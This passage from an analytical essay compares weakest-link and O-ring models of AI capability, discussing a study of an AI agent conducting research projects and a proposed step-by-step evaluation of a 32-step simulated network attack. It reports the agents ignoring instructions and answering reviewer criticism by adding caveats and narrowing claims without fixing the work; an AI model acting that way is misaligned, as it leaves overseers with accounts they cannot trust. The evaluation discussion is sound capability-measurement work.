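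Anthropic also says that Claude now produces so much code that human code review has become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that have not become faster limit the overall gain. This observation is also self-reported, and it fits the economists' weak-link models.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study that tested an AI agent on whole research projects. The researchers gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for computing. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference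 submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they scored one of the agent's papers 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing computing environments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one fault in the software that ran the agents. They also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The engineering went better than most collaborators had expected. Before the study, nine of eleven thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

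The research decisions were much weaker. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, inconclusive experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

The agents also obtained AI reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the same problems as the human reviews. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. This resembles a failure to combine two skills, since the system could detect a fault but did not use that information to correct it. However, the evidence that it could detect faults is limited, because its own reviewer never recommended acceptance and may simply reject everything.

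Strong engineering combined with weak judgement broadly fits the weakest-skill model. But Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures, including poor use of resources and a tendency to ignore instructions, and the collaborators disagree about whether the underlying problem is creativity, judgement or an inability to abandon an idea. No single weakness stands out in the reviewers' separate scores either. On a scale from 1 to 4, the first paper received 2 for quality, 1 for clarity, 2 for significance and 3 for originality. The second received 1 for quality and 2 for each of the other criteria. Several skills may have to improve before such a system can produce good research.

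The original authors were impressed by the failed papers' literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, which supports Christiano's view that incomplete systems can be useful. The study is small, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

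### The missing measurements

Testing the analogy with random graphs requires measuring the component skills and the composite on the same series of models, which few studies do. The experiments with shapes and artificial sentences track both through training, but only in small models on artificial tasks. AISI tests both on large models, but its short tasks do not correspond to the 32 steps of the simulated network. Kirgis and colleagues examined finished projects at one point in time, so their study cannot show what happens as the weaker skills improve.

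Once the list of skills is fixed, evaluators could test each of the 32 steps of the simulated network separately, starting each test with all earlier steps complete. Otherwise, a model that stalls at step 11 never reaches step 20, and evaluators cannot measure its ability there. If the rate of complete attacks were much lower than the product of the 32 success rates, that would suggest problems between the steps, such as lost information or poor planning.

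Evaluators would also have to repeat this for successive models. If one step lagged far behind the others and the rate of complete attacks rose only when that step improved, that would support the weakest-skill model. If all the steps improved slightly and the rate rose steeply, the O-ring model with many similar skills would fit better.

Such a test would need far more than ten attempts per model. If each of the 32 steps succeeds 96% of the time, 27% of attempts complete the attack, compared with 72% if each step succeeds 99% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 96% and 99% in a single step, at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 400 attempts per model. Testing all 32 steps this way would take nearly 13,000 attempts per model.
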